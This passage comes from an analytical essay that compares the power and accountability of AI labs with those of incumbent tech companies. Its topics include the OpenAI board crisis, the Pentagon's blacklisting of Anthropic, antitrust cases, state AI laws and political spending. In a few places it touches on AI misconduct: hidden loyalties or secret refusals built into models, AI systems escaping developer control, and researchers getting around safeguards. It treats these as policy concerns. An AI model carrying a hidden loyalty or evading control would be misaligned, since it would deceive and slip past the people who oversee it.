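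Formal control is dangerous only when a leader also has the means to do harm. Meta's models are currently weaker than OpenAI's and Anthropic's, so Zuckerberg has less to misuse than Altman or Amodei, apart from Meta's enormous audience. If Meta caught up, he would control a frontier model and no one could overrule him.

### Five days at OpenAI

The events of November 2023 are the best evidence of what happens when a frontier developer's board tries to use its legal powers. On Friday, November 17, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the six directors made the decision. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three people from outside the company. Greg Brockman, the chairman, lost that position and resigned the same day. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars but had no seat on the board, learned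 of the decision only shortly before the public did.

Over the weekend, investors and senior staff pressed the directors to bring Altman back. The directors refused, and late on Sunday they appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch, as interim chief executive. Within hours Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

On Monday, employees published a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned, and wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone at OpenAI. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees signed the letter, including Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat. A law firm that reviewed the events concluded that the board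 had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

The board's legal powers worked as written, since no shareholder could outvote it and no court reversed its decision. It lost because it could not keep the company running. The directors made this worse by giving almost no explanation, which left employees little reason to take their side. Former directors have since testified that Altman misled them, as Gioino reported. If they had presented that evidence when they dismissed him, with a credible successor ready, they might have won. The episode shows that a board needs support from the staff as well as the right to dismiss, though one badly prepared attempt does not prove that every such attempt would fail.

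The staff had more power than the directors and used it to restore their leader. Some probably thought the board had made a terrible mistake. Employees also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. The episode weakens the hope that researchers will restrain a chief executive, at least when he is popular and the accusation is vague. Researchers might behave differently if the accusation were that he had built a hidden loyalty into a model. As AI takes over more research, employees' threats to resign will be less effective. That would have helped the directors in 2023, but it would also help a chief executive ignore objections.

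Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board, but it decided the outcome by offering jobs to OpenAI's employees. They could have threatened to resign without that offer, but it made the threat practical to carry out. Few other companies could have given them enough chips to continue their work, and Microsoft also had rights to use OpenAI's technology. If the directors had held out, most of OpenAI's researchers might have moved to Microsoft, and one of the world's richest incumbents would have absorbed the leading lab. The lab's internal check failed partly because an incumbent was ready to hire its staff, so the incident counts against both kinds of company.

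Microsoft would still have some of that leverage in another crisis. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until AGI is verified, whichever comes first. However, OpenAI is now freer to rent compute elsewhere.

Fried and his coauthor Idan Reiter compare OpenAI's board with that of Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors decided not to renew the license of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. After boycotts and lawsuits, Unilever overrode the directors and gave the licensee permanent rights to sell it in Israel and the territories Israel controls. At OpenAI, too, most of the directors who worried about Altman are gone, and he is still there. Fried and Reiter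 know of only three companies that have tried using such guardians to protect a mission, and Anthropic's have not yet faced a serious conflict.

### DeepMind's attempt to gain independence

Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and DeepMind's founders spent years trying to loosen Google's control. Parmy Olson reported in The Wall Street Journal in May 2021 that they had sought an independent legal structure like those nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google ended the talks that spring. A board made up mostly of senior Google executives became responsible for overseeing the ethics of DeepMind's work. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group.

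OpenAI's directors had legal authority over the business but too little practical power to use it. DeepMind's founders lacked both when they negotiated with Google for independence. Google owned their company and paid for its compute, and no rival was ready to hire the entire staff and give them the rights to their own work. The negotiations ended quietly, so by the time most people learned that DeepMind could have become independent, Google had already ruled it out. When an incumbent owns a frontier developer, the developer's doubts about its owner can change nothing and never lead to a public dispute. That makes the incumbent more stable, but regulators don't get the kind of warning that OpenAI's crisis gave them.

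We cannot know whether an independent DeepMind would have been safer. Its founders might have gained power that Google's executives now share, and they would have needed money from someone. Either way, the reasons they gave Google closely resemble those other people gave for founding OpenAI.

### Leaders who believe in a mission

Emails made public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI show that its founders wanted to keep Google from controlling AGI. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop advanced AI, and that "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first." By September 2017 the founders were arguing about who should control a proposed for-profit company. Sutskever and Brockman reminded Musk that they had set out to "avoid an AGI dictatorship" and that he feared one under Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. They objected that Musk's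 terms would let him become a dictator if he chose to. They also questioned why Altman wanted so badly to be chief executive. A few months later, Musk argued that OpenAI could compete with Google only by attaching itself to Tesla, his car company.

These emails can be read as evidence that a mission restrains leaders. Sutskever and Brockman cited OpenAI's purpose when they refused terms from its richest backer, even though they needed money. Leaders who only wanted profit would have had less reason to object. Employees who join for the mission may also be more willing to resign or speak out when leaders betray it. Few directors of an ordinary company would consider letting it be destroyed, but according to the employees' letter, members of OpenAI's 2023 board told executives that doing so "would be consistent with the mission."

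The same emails support the opposite argument, that a mission lets leaders justify taking power for good ends. If leaders think the wrong person might soon build AGI, building it first looks like a duty, and any rule that slows them down looks dangerous. The founders' fear of one powerful company led them to create another, and led Musk to propose putting it under a third. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that people in Silicon Valley "really think that what they’re doing is for the good of humanity." Executives who believe this might hesitate less than those who know they are being selfish. They also have less reason to hide what they are doing, so they can ask colleagues to help, and those colleagues might agree.

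I find the second argument more persuasive when leaders decide for themselves what the mission requires, and the first when someone else can enforce it. We can learn little about this from gifts of money. Anthropic's founders have promised to give away most of their wealth, which suggests that they are not mainly after money, but they kept the special share that lets them vote as if they had given away nothing. They did let a trust elect most of the board, which is a more relevant sacrifice, even if they could overturn that arrangement with the employees' help.

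Incumbents rarely claim such a mission now, and their leaders' motives are easier to predict. A company that wants profit has good reason to dominate a market and lobby its regulators, but less reason to take over a state, which would put a very profitable business at risk. This comparison favors incumbents more on the risk of a deliberate seizure of power than on the risk of economic dominance. It also depends on who leads the company. Musk, who helped found OpenAI to stop Google, now runs an incumbent.

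### The statement against Anthropic

On November 18, 2026, a broad coalition accused Anthropic of a "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good" and called on people to reject it. In *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organized by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, the coalition also wrote that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company." The signatories included the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart, the law professor Lawrence Lessig and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI development to go as fast as possible. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week.

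Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reported the Center's charges against Anthropic. The Center accuses Anthropic of warning that AI capable of improving itself could be dangerous while presenting that capability to investors as an advantage. Anthropic's filing supports this charge. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve such self-improvement. The Center also accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills, and of dropping its unilateral commitments to pause when it revised its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026.

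The charge that Anthropic dropped its commitments is serious because the company removed a limit it had set for itself. This does not make Anthropic worse than its main competitors, which have weakened similar pledges. The signatories acknowledge that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, but they complain that Anthropic alone uses a reputation for safety to win investors, employees and political influence. If they are right, that reputation could make people slower to object when Anthropic gains power, a danger that Meta hardly poses.

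Some signatories have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, and Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, has advised xAI. Rivalry is unlikely to explain the whole statement, given the range of people who signed it. The signatories probably do not agree on a remedy, since some want AI development to stop and others want it to speed up.

Anthropic argues that pausing alone would let less careful developers set the pace. According to Mowshowitz, its filing takes the same position on slowing down in general. Anthropic will accept outside evaluators inside the company, but it wants any slowdown to apply across the industry. The Center for AI Safety replies in *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* that looser commitments speed up AI development, which gives every company a reason to loosen its commitments further. Anthropic may well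 be right that a pause by one lab would achieve little, but the same reasoning would excuse any lab near the front of the race from pausing, however much power it had already gained. It also leaves the decision about when to stop with the company's own leaders unless a government takes it from them.

In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits Anthropic with taking bold stands at substantial cost, and argues that a company can be the best available option and still not be good enough.

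## Court cases and government orders

The state can restrain a company's leaders when its directors and shareholders do not. American governments have restrained large tech companies mainly through antitrust lawsuits, which run for years before a judge orders anything. In 2026 the Trump administration restrained Anthropic, a specialist AI lab, with orders that took effect within days, and left the courts to review them afterwards.

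### Three antitrust cases

American antitrust law allows a company to have a monopoly but forbids it from gaining or keeping one by shutting out competitors rather than offering a better product. The government has to prove in court that the company did this.

The Justice Department and a group of states sued Microsoft in May 1998. Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson found that the company had protected its Windows monopoly by making it hard for computer makers and internet providers to offer Netscape, a rival web browser that might have made Windows less important. In June 2000 he ordered Microsoft to split in two. A year later the federal appeals court in Washington unanimously upheld his main finding, but it overturned the breakup and took him off the case because he had secretly given interviews about it. In November 2002 another judge approved a settlement that kept Microsoft as one company.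 It required Microsoft to let computer makers promote rival software and to give other developers technical details that helped their programs work with Windows. Microsoft remained under court supervision until 2011.

The settlement's terms may understate the effect of the antitrust case against Microsoft. Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, said in 2019 that the company lost the market for phone operating systems because the case had distracted it. Larry Page and Sergey Brin founded Google four months after the government sued, when Microsoft had to be careful about how it treated new companies.

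In October 2020 the Justice Department and a group of states brought a similar case against Google. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had unlawfully kept its monopoly in search. The case concerned deals that made Google the default search engine in Apple's and Mozilla's browsers and on Android phones, according to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*. Mulholland (2026), in *Why we’re appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*, argues on Google's behalf that people use its search engine because they want to, and that Apple and Mozilla chose it for its quality.

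Mehta announced his remedies in September 2025 and left most of the business intact. Google kept its Chrome browser, and Bloomberg's *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026) described the new limits on its contracts, which also cover its AI apps, as modest. Google can still pay Apple for a place on iPhones, but not for an exclusive one. Mehta held back partly because chatbots such as ChatGPT had begun to compete with search engines, so a specialist lab's success helped a large tech company avoid a breakup. Google must also share some search data with competitors, but MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026) reported in May that it had not yet had to share any because a technical committee had not settled the terms. Both sides have appealed. The appeals court had not scheduled a hearing when the Justice Department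 filed its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026) on October 21, six years after the case began.

The FTC sued Meta, then called Facebook, in December 2020, accusing it of buying Instagram and WhatsApp to get rid of competitors. Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta in November 2025 because the FTC had not shown that Meta still had a monopoly. By the time of the trial, TikTok and YouTube were competing for the same users. The ruling required no changes to Meta's business. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

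Judges found unlawful conduct at two of the three companies, but none of the three has been broken up. The Meta case also shows that delay can defeat a lawsuit, because the market changed while the case was in court. That problem is likely to be worse in AI because AI changes quickly. For example, ChatGPT did not exist when the government sued Google and Meta.

Antitrust law also does not address much of the danger. Alphabet has built its own chips, data centers and models, and a company can do this without shutting out competitors. A judge in a monopoly case would have no reason to ask what a company's leaders might do with an unreleased model.

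### What the Defense Department demanded from Anthropic

The US government has not brought a comparable monopoly case against OpenAI or Anthropic. Its fiercest dispute with a lab was over how the military could use the lab's product. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts, most of them undisputed, in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

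American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do and had no technical way to prevent a prohibited use.

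That autumn the Defense Department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to other suppliers by ordering the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

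On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private production for national defense, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

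Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and about an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Some agencies blocked Claude the same day. The formal letters designating Anthropic a supply chain risk arrived the following week. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) calls this the first such designation of an American company. In 2010, Congress had created one of the powers Hegseth used, out of concern that adversaries would sabotage military computer systems.

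The military contract was a small loss for Anthropic. At $100 million a year, it would be worth less than 0.2% of the company's revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. The ban on dealing with military contractors was far more dangerous, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all work for the military. Taken literally, it would have cut Anthropic off from its main sources of compute and from the cloud marketplaces that sell its models. A lab that relies on other companies for compute and sales can lose both if a government threatens those companies. Alphabet would be much less exposed to such an order.

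OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. According to Open Forum's *Gods and demons*, OpenAI said its contract contained the same safeguards the Pentagon had just rejected. Amodei told his employees that the arrangement was "safety theater." Either way, the Pentagon had another frontier supplier almost immediately. The episode fits Hadshar's warning that companies can restrain a government only if they refuse together.

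### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two federal courts on March 9. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the designation it was reviewing. According to MeriTalk, the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military procurement during an active conflict.

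Lin, who had the other case, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on August 27. The court held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, punished it without the fair process the Constitution requires, and misused the supply-chain law. Government lawyers had by then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so their remaining argument was that Anthropic could not be trusted. Lin doubted that officials had really feared sabotage. The morning after Hegseth signed the designation, a senior Pentagon official wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here" on a new contract. Other agencies later worked with Anthropic on its Mythos model.

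On September 25 the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the second law, by two votes to one. The majority considered the designation reasonable and rejected the retaliation claim, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the department reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it from doing authorized work.

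The disagreement is partly about timing. Lin found that Anthropic cannot alter a model once the military has installed it, but Anthropic also trains the models that will replace it. Katsas's worry resembles Forethought's warning about hidden loyalties, since a developer could in principle build a secret refusal into a future model. Lin saw no evidence that Anthropic would do this. Google and OpenAI could be suspected of the same thing, because nobody can fully inspect their models either. If that suspicion justifies excluding one supplier, the government could on the same grounds exclude any frontier developer that annoys it.

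The department can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and excluding it from defense work. Lin blocked the wider orders covering other agencies and contractors' private business, though Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case it had lost. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed three major pro-executive panel rulings since 2018.

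Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business. Its revenue still grew quickly, and it went public while the designation was in force. The dispute limited what Anthropic could sell to one customer but did little to reduce its power in commercial markets.

### An order that took two models offline

In June the government led Anthropic to withdraw its best products. On June 12 the Commerce Department sent the company a letter saying it needed an export license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States, could use its Mythos or Fable models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed Commerce had sent the letter. Anthropic said it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. Mayer Brown's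 *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter's legal basis as novel. Commerce had told companies for years that using software remotely, without receiving its code, was not an export.

The order's breadth was also new. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce regularly sends such private letters, but they usually restrict what can be sold to particular buyers that may be involved in weapons programs. This one covered every foreign national. On June 26 Commerce let certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos again. It ended the directive on June 30, as Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* records. One customer, which had employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, but it lasted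 only 18 days, and a court can rarely finish a review in that time.

Officials reportedly acted after an American company warned them that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards to access their hacking abilities. Citing press reports, the Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* identifies the company as Amazon. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and common to other models. If the reports are right, a supplier did act as an outside check on a lab, but by going to the government rather than cutting off the lab's access to its data centers.

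That suggests the earlier doubts about suppliers were slightly too pessimistic. Amazon acted despite its financial stake in Anthropic, but the two companies also compete, and the public never saw the evidence. An incumbent that hosts a lab's models is well placed to find their flaws, and since June it also knows how much a private warning to Washington can achieve. Even if Amazon's only motive was safety, a less scrupulous supplier could use such a warning to harm a competitor.

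On the day that Commerce loosened the directive, another developer announced that, at the government's request, it would release its new models first to a small group of partners. It also shared the partners' names with officials. An executive order of June 2 had already set up a voluntary arrangement that gives the government early access to new frontier models. The Cairo Review calls this trend "soft nationalization," in which labs stay in private hands while officials gain more say over what they release and to whom. The executive order also applies to incumbents with frontier models, but Commerce singled out Anthropic in June for reasons that are unclear.

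### Federal subpoenas and state laws

The FTC, which had reported on the labs' cloud partnerships in January 2025, began investigating possible violations of consumer protection law in the summer of 2026. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency wanted records about safety incidents, the companies' safeguards and their privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could be costly and could change how the company designs its models.

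It is too early to count the FTC's investigation as a restraint on either lab. The agency has proved nothing against them, and it can act here only against unfair and deceptive practices, such as promising customers more safety than a product delivers. The agency also told Axios that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

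Three states have written laws specifically for developers of frontier models. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes New York's law and compares it with the other two. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains the audits Illinois requires.

| State and law | In force | Main duties of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
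| New York, RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |

California's law defines a frontier developer by the computing used to train its models, with a threshold of 10²⁶ basic arithmetic operations. It places the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the same figure New York uses. California counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so Alphabet could not avoid these duties by citing DeepMind's revenue alone. OpenAI and Anthropic are far above the revenue threshold. A young lab with a frontier model but little revenue would have lighter duties.

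These state laws treat an incumbent and a lab alike if both train frontier models. They do not cover a company simply because it owns data centers, makes chips or has billions of users. Amazon and Microsoft therefore fall under them only if their own models are large enough, however much compute they supply to the labs. As a result, the laws cover almost all of a specialist lab's business but only part of an incumbent's.

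The fines are small for companies of this size. New York can impose up to $1 million for a first violation. Alphabet took in that much revenue about every 80 seconds in 2025, and Anthropic did so about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Bad publicity and the risk of further lawsuits probably matter more to either company than the fine does.

The laws also target dangers other than concentrated power. California's mainly covers catastrophes such as a biological attack, a major cyberattack or an AI system that escapes its developer's control. But it does require large developers to tell state officials about catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. This is one of the few legal duties in America that cover internal deployment, where theorists expect a seizure of power to begin. A chief executive planning a seizure would be unlikely to report it, but the whistleblower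 protections might help an employee who found out.

### Reading the two records side by side

Large tech companies have a longer record in court than AI labs, partly because they are older. When the government brought monopoly cases against them, Microsoft was 23 years old, Google was 22 and Facebook was 16. OpenAI is about to turn 11 and Anthropic is five. Neither has had the time or the market share to attract such a case, so their shorter record is not evidence that they behave better in markets or that courts could not reach them.

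The labs' record is also misleading, because most of it concerns one company, Anthropic, and one administration. OpenAI has had a much easier relationship with the Pentagon. The attorneys general of Delaware and California used negotiation to make OpenAI keep its nonprofit in charge, and they published the result, without the public conflict of the Anthropic dispute.

An antitrust case gives an incumbent years to argue, appeal and keep earning, whereas Hegseth gave Anthropic three days. Speed would be valuable if a company were close to seizing power, since a lawsuit that lasted until 2032 would be useless. But courts are least able to restrain officials in time when those officials can act within days, and two courts have disagreed about whether they acted lawfully against Anthropic.

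Restraining a company is also different from transferring its power to the government. An antitrust decree limits a company without giving officials any new use of its products, whereas the Pentagon's demand would have increased what the government could do with Claude. Both forbidden uses would give a head of state the independence from soldiers and officials that Forethought and Amodei worry about. On this reading, Anthropic acted as an outside check on the government, but a weak one because it could not see whether the military kept to the contract.

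The opposing case is also serious. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) speaks for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier of critical military AI keeping control over lawful uses. The Open Forum article adds that a democratic state exists to serve all its people and answers to them, while a company answers to investors. Giving a few founders a permanent say over military operations would be a questionable safeguard, and the next company to use that power might have worse reasons.

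That argument supports the department's right to buy from someone else, which Lin also accepted, but not an attempt to stop Anthropic from doing business with companies that have nothing to do with weapons. The June directive is harder to judge because Commerce never published the order or the evidence. Commerce may have had good reasons to worry about hacking, and it reversed itself within weeks, but nobody outside the government could tell whether officials were protecting the public or punishing a company they already disliked.

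### Whether an incumbent would get the same treatment

The legal powers that the administration used against Anthropic also apply to incumbents. Commerce could send Google a letter about Gemini, and Hegseth could designate Microsoft a supply-chain risk, but these actions would be much more disruptive for the government. The Defense Department gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, and other models could do much of the same work. In 2022, the department divided a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Those companies run the systems that other suppliers' AI runs on, and federal employees use Microsoft's software to write letters and send email. Dropping one of them could take years and would disrupt the department's work long before it hurt the company.

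An incumbent would also be harder to hurt, because it could lose every federal customer and still have its advertising or retail business. Voters would notice, too, if its AI were switched off. Anthropic's customers were annoyed when Fable was switched off for 18 days, but losing the AI in Google's search engine would affect billions of people.

Incumbents still do not seem to feel entirely safe. Their trade associations filed briefs for Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, as did employees of Google and OpenAI. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's warning that the ruling exposes other American businesses to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. An incumbent might well give in earlier as a result, without a public fight. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. If incumbents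 keep their contracts by agreeing to everything, the government's dependence on them won't restrain it, and both sides will gain power.

Governments can also take control of a company they want to use. Trump has shown interest in public stakes in the leading labs, and the government already owns part of Intel, an incumbent chipmaker that was struggling when it sold the stake. Whether a company is struggling may matter more than whether it is an incumbent or a specialist lab. Schneier and Sanders propose nationalizing OpenAI and Anthropic if investors lose faith in them, and running their computing like a public water or electricity utility. Their plan excludes Alphabet, which is unlikely to need a rescue. Public ownership would put the labs under Congress's supervision, but it would also give the government the frontier models whose use Anthropic had tried to limit.

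China has shown that a state can coerce even an incumbent on which its economy relies. In November 2020, shortly after Alibaba's founder Jack Ma criticized financial regulators, they halted the public offering of its affiliate Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin. In April 2021 another agency fined Alibaba about $2.8 billion, less than four months after opening an investigation. Chinese courts were no real obstacle. The government could act this quickly because it lacked independent checks, so its approach is a poor model for preventing the concentration of power.

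AT&T is the best American precedent for breaking up a company whose network the government depends on heavily. In 1981 the Defense Department urged the Justice Department to drop its antitrust case against AT&T, warning that a breakup would endanger military communications. The Justice Department went ahead, and AT&T gave up its local telephone companies on January 1, 1984, a little more than nine years after the lawsuit began.

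## Lobbying and election spending disclosures

Companies also try to shape the rules before any court or agency applies them, and American law requires them to disclose part of this effort. Companies report their federal lobbying spending every quarter, and political committees report to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) what they raise and spend on federal elections.

### The gap in lobbying

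Meta spent more on federal lobbying in 2025 than any other company, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. OpenAI and Anthropic started far lower, each spending less than $300,000 in 2023, when Meta and Amazon each spent about $19 million.

| Company | Kind | Federal lobbying, 2025 | Federal lobbying, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Incumbent | $26.3 million | $13.1 million |
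| Amazon | Incumbent | $17.9 million | $8.8 million |
| Alphabet | Incumbent | $13.1 million | About $6.5 million |
| Microsoft | Incumbent | $9.4 million | About $5 million |
| OpenAI | Focused lab | About $3 million | $2.2 million |
| Anthropic | Focused lab | About $3 million | $3.5 million |

The 2026 figures for Alphabet, Microsoft and the labs come from a Financial Times analysis that the Norwegian news site digi.no summarized in *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. The Meta and Amazon figures are sums of the quarterly amounts in Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and Quartz (2026).

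In 2025 the four incumbents spent about 11 times as much on lobbying as the two labs. In the first half of 2026 the ratio fell to about six, because the incumbents' spending hardly changed while OpenAI's nearly doubled from a year earlier and Anthropic's nearly tripled. The labs' growth probably continued over the summer. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the news division of the government watchdog POGO, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent 61% more in the third quarter than a year earlier. Meta's spending rose only from $5.8 million to $5.9 million, judging by Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) and Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

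These totals vary by source. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) reports that Alphabet spent $5.3 million in the second quarter. Adding the nonprofit's first-quarter figure of $4.1 million, which Tech Oversight republished, gives $9.4 million for the half year, nearly 50% more than the Financial Times figure. Issue One may include subsidiaries or outside lobbying firms that the Financial Times count leaves out. Both counts show the incumbents spending more than the specialist labs.

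The order changes if each company's lobbying is divided by its revenue. For 2025:

- Meta: $26.3 million ÷ $201 billion ≈ 0.013%, or about $130 for every $1 million of revenue.
- OpenAI: $3 million ÷ $13 billion ≈ 0.023%, or about $230 for every $1 million of revenue.

On the same measure, Alphabet spent about $33 and Amazon about $25, so Meta is closer to OpenAI than to the other incumbents. The ratio shows how much politics matters to a company compared with its other costs, but it measures influence poorly. A small company has to spend as much as a large one to get a senator's time, and Alphabet paid for 111 lobbyists in the second quarter, by Issue One's count.

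These totals overstate the incumbents' lead in AI lobbying because they also cover lobbying on digital taxes, privacy, content moderation and children's safety online, with no breakdown by subject. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lobbyists concentrated on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, among other issues. A large general staff still helps in an AI dispute, because lobbyists who have spent years discussing taxes with a committee chair can raise AI at the next meeting.

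### Who paid for the AI super PACs

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Companies and their executives can give to one directly.

| Group | Main known funders | Whose money | What it wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, $25 million | Mostly executives and investors | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws |
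| Meta's committees | Meta, $65 million, of which it got back $25 million | Company | State politicians friendly to AI |
| Public First | Anthropic; its CEO Dario Amodei, $1 million | Mostly company | Stronger safeguards |

OpenAI's president, Brockman, and investors in the company helped fund Leading the Future, the largest network, but OpenAI itself did not. Brockman's first gift was about eight times what OpenAI spent on lobbying in 2025. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported that he withdrew a second planned gift of $25 million, partly because OpenAI's staff revolted. This shows that employees can still restrain an executive, at least when they dislike a plan and it is public. Some AI researchers, including one at OpenAI, have given money to the other side. Curi put total spending by AI safety groups and individual donors at $48 million.

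Meta used company money to give $45 million to a committee called the American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million to a group in California, according to a New York Times report cited in *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026). The two groups returned $25 million in July and August, which a Meta spokesperson described only as "adjustments." The remaining $40 million equals about 18 months of Meta's lobbying spending. Shareholders who object to such donations can do little, because Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes.

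*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the Public First super PACs, on condition that the money not be used on elections. Molly White's publication Citation Needed, which tracks political money, nevertheless names Anthropic as the network's chief funder. The condition may matter less than it appears to, because if Anthropic pays for the nonprofit's research and advertising, the nonprofit can spend other donors' money on candidates.

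Both networks also have affiliated nonprofits that don't have to name their donors. Leading the Future said in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). By early July, its three super PACs had reported only $75.8 million to the FEC. Pledges and money held by the nonprofit may explain the difference. Public First's super PACs had reported raising $9.2 million and spending $20.8 million, which is possible because committees must report large election expenses within a day or two but can report their donors weeks later.

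Money is also difficult to trace after a committee spends it. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's findings, notes that Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules.

### New York, South Carolina and the safe seats

The two networks' biggest contest was the June Democratic primary for a Manhattan congressional seat. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a New York state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act. Stan reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge counts slightly less, $21.3 million for both networks combined. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned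 on AI safety.

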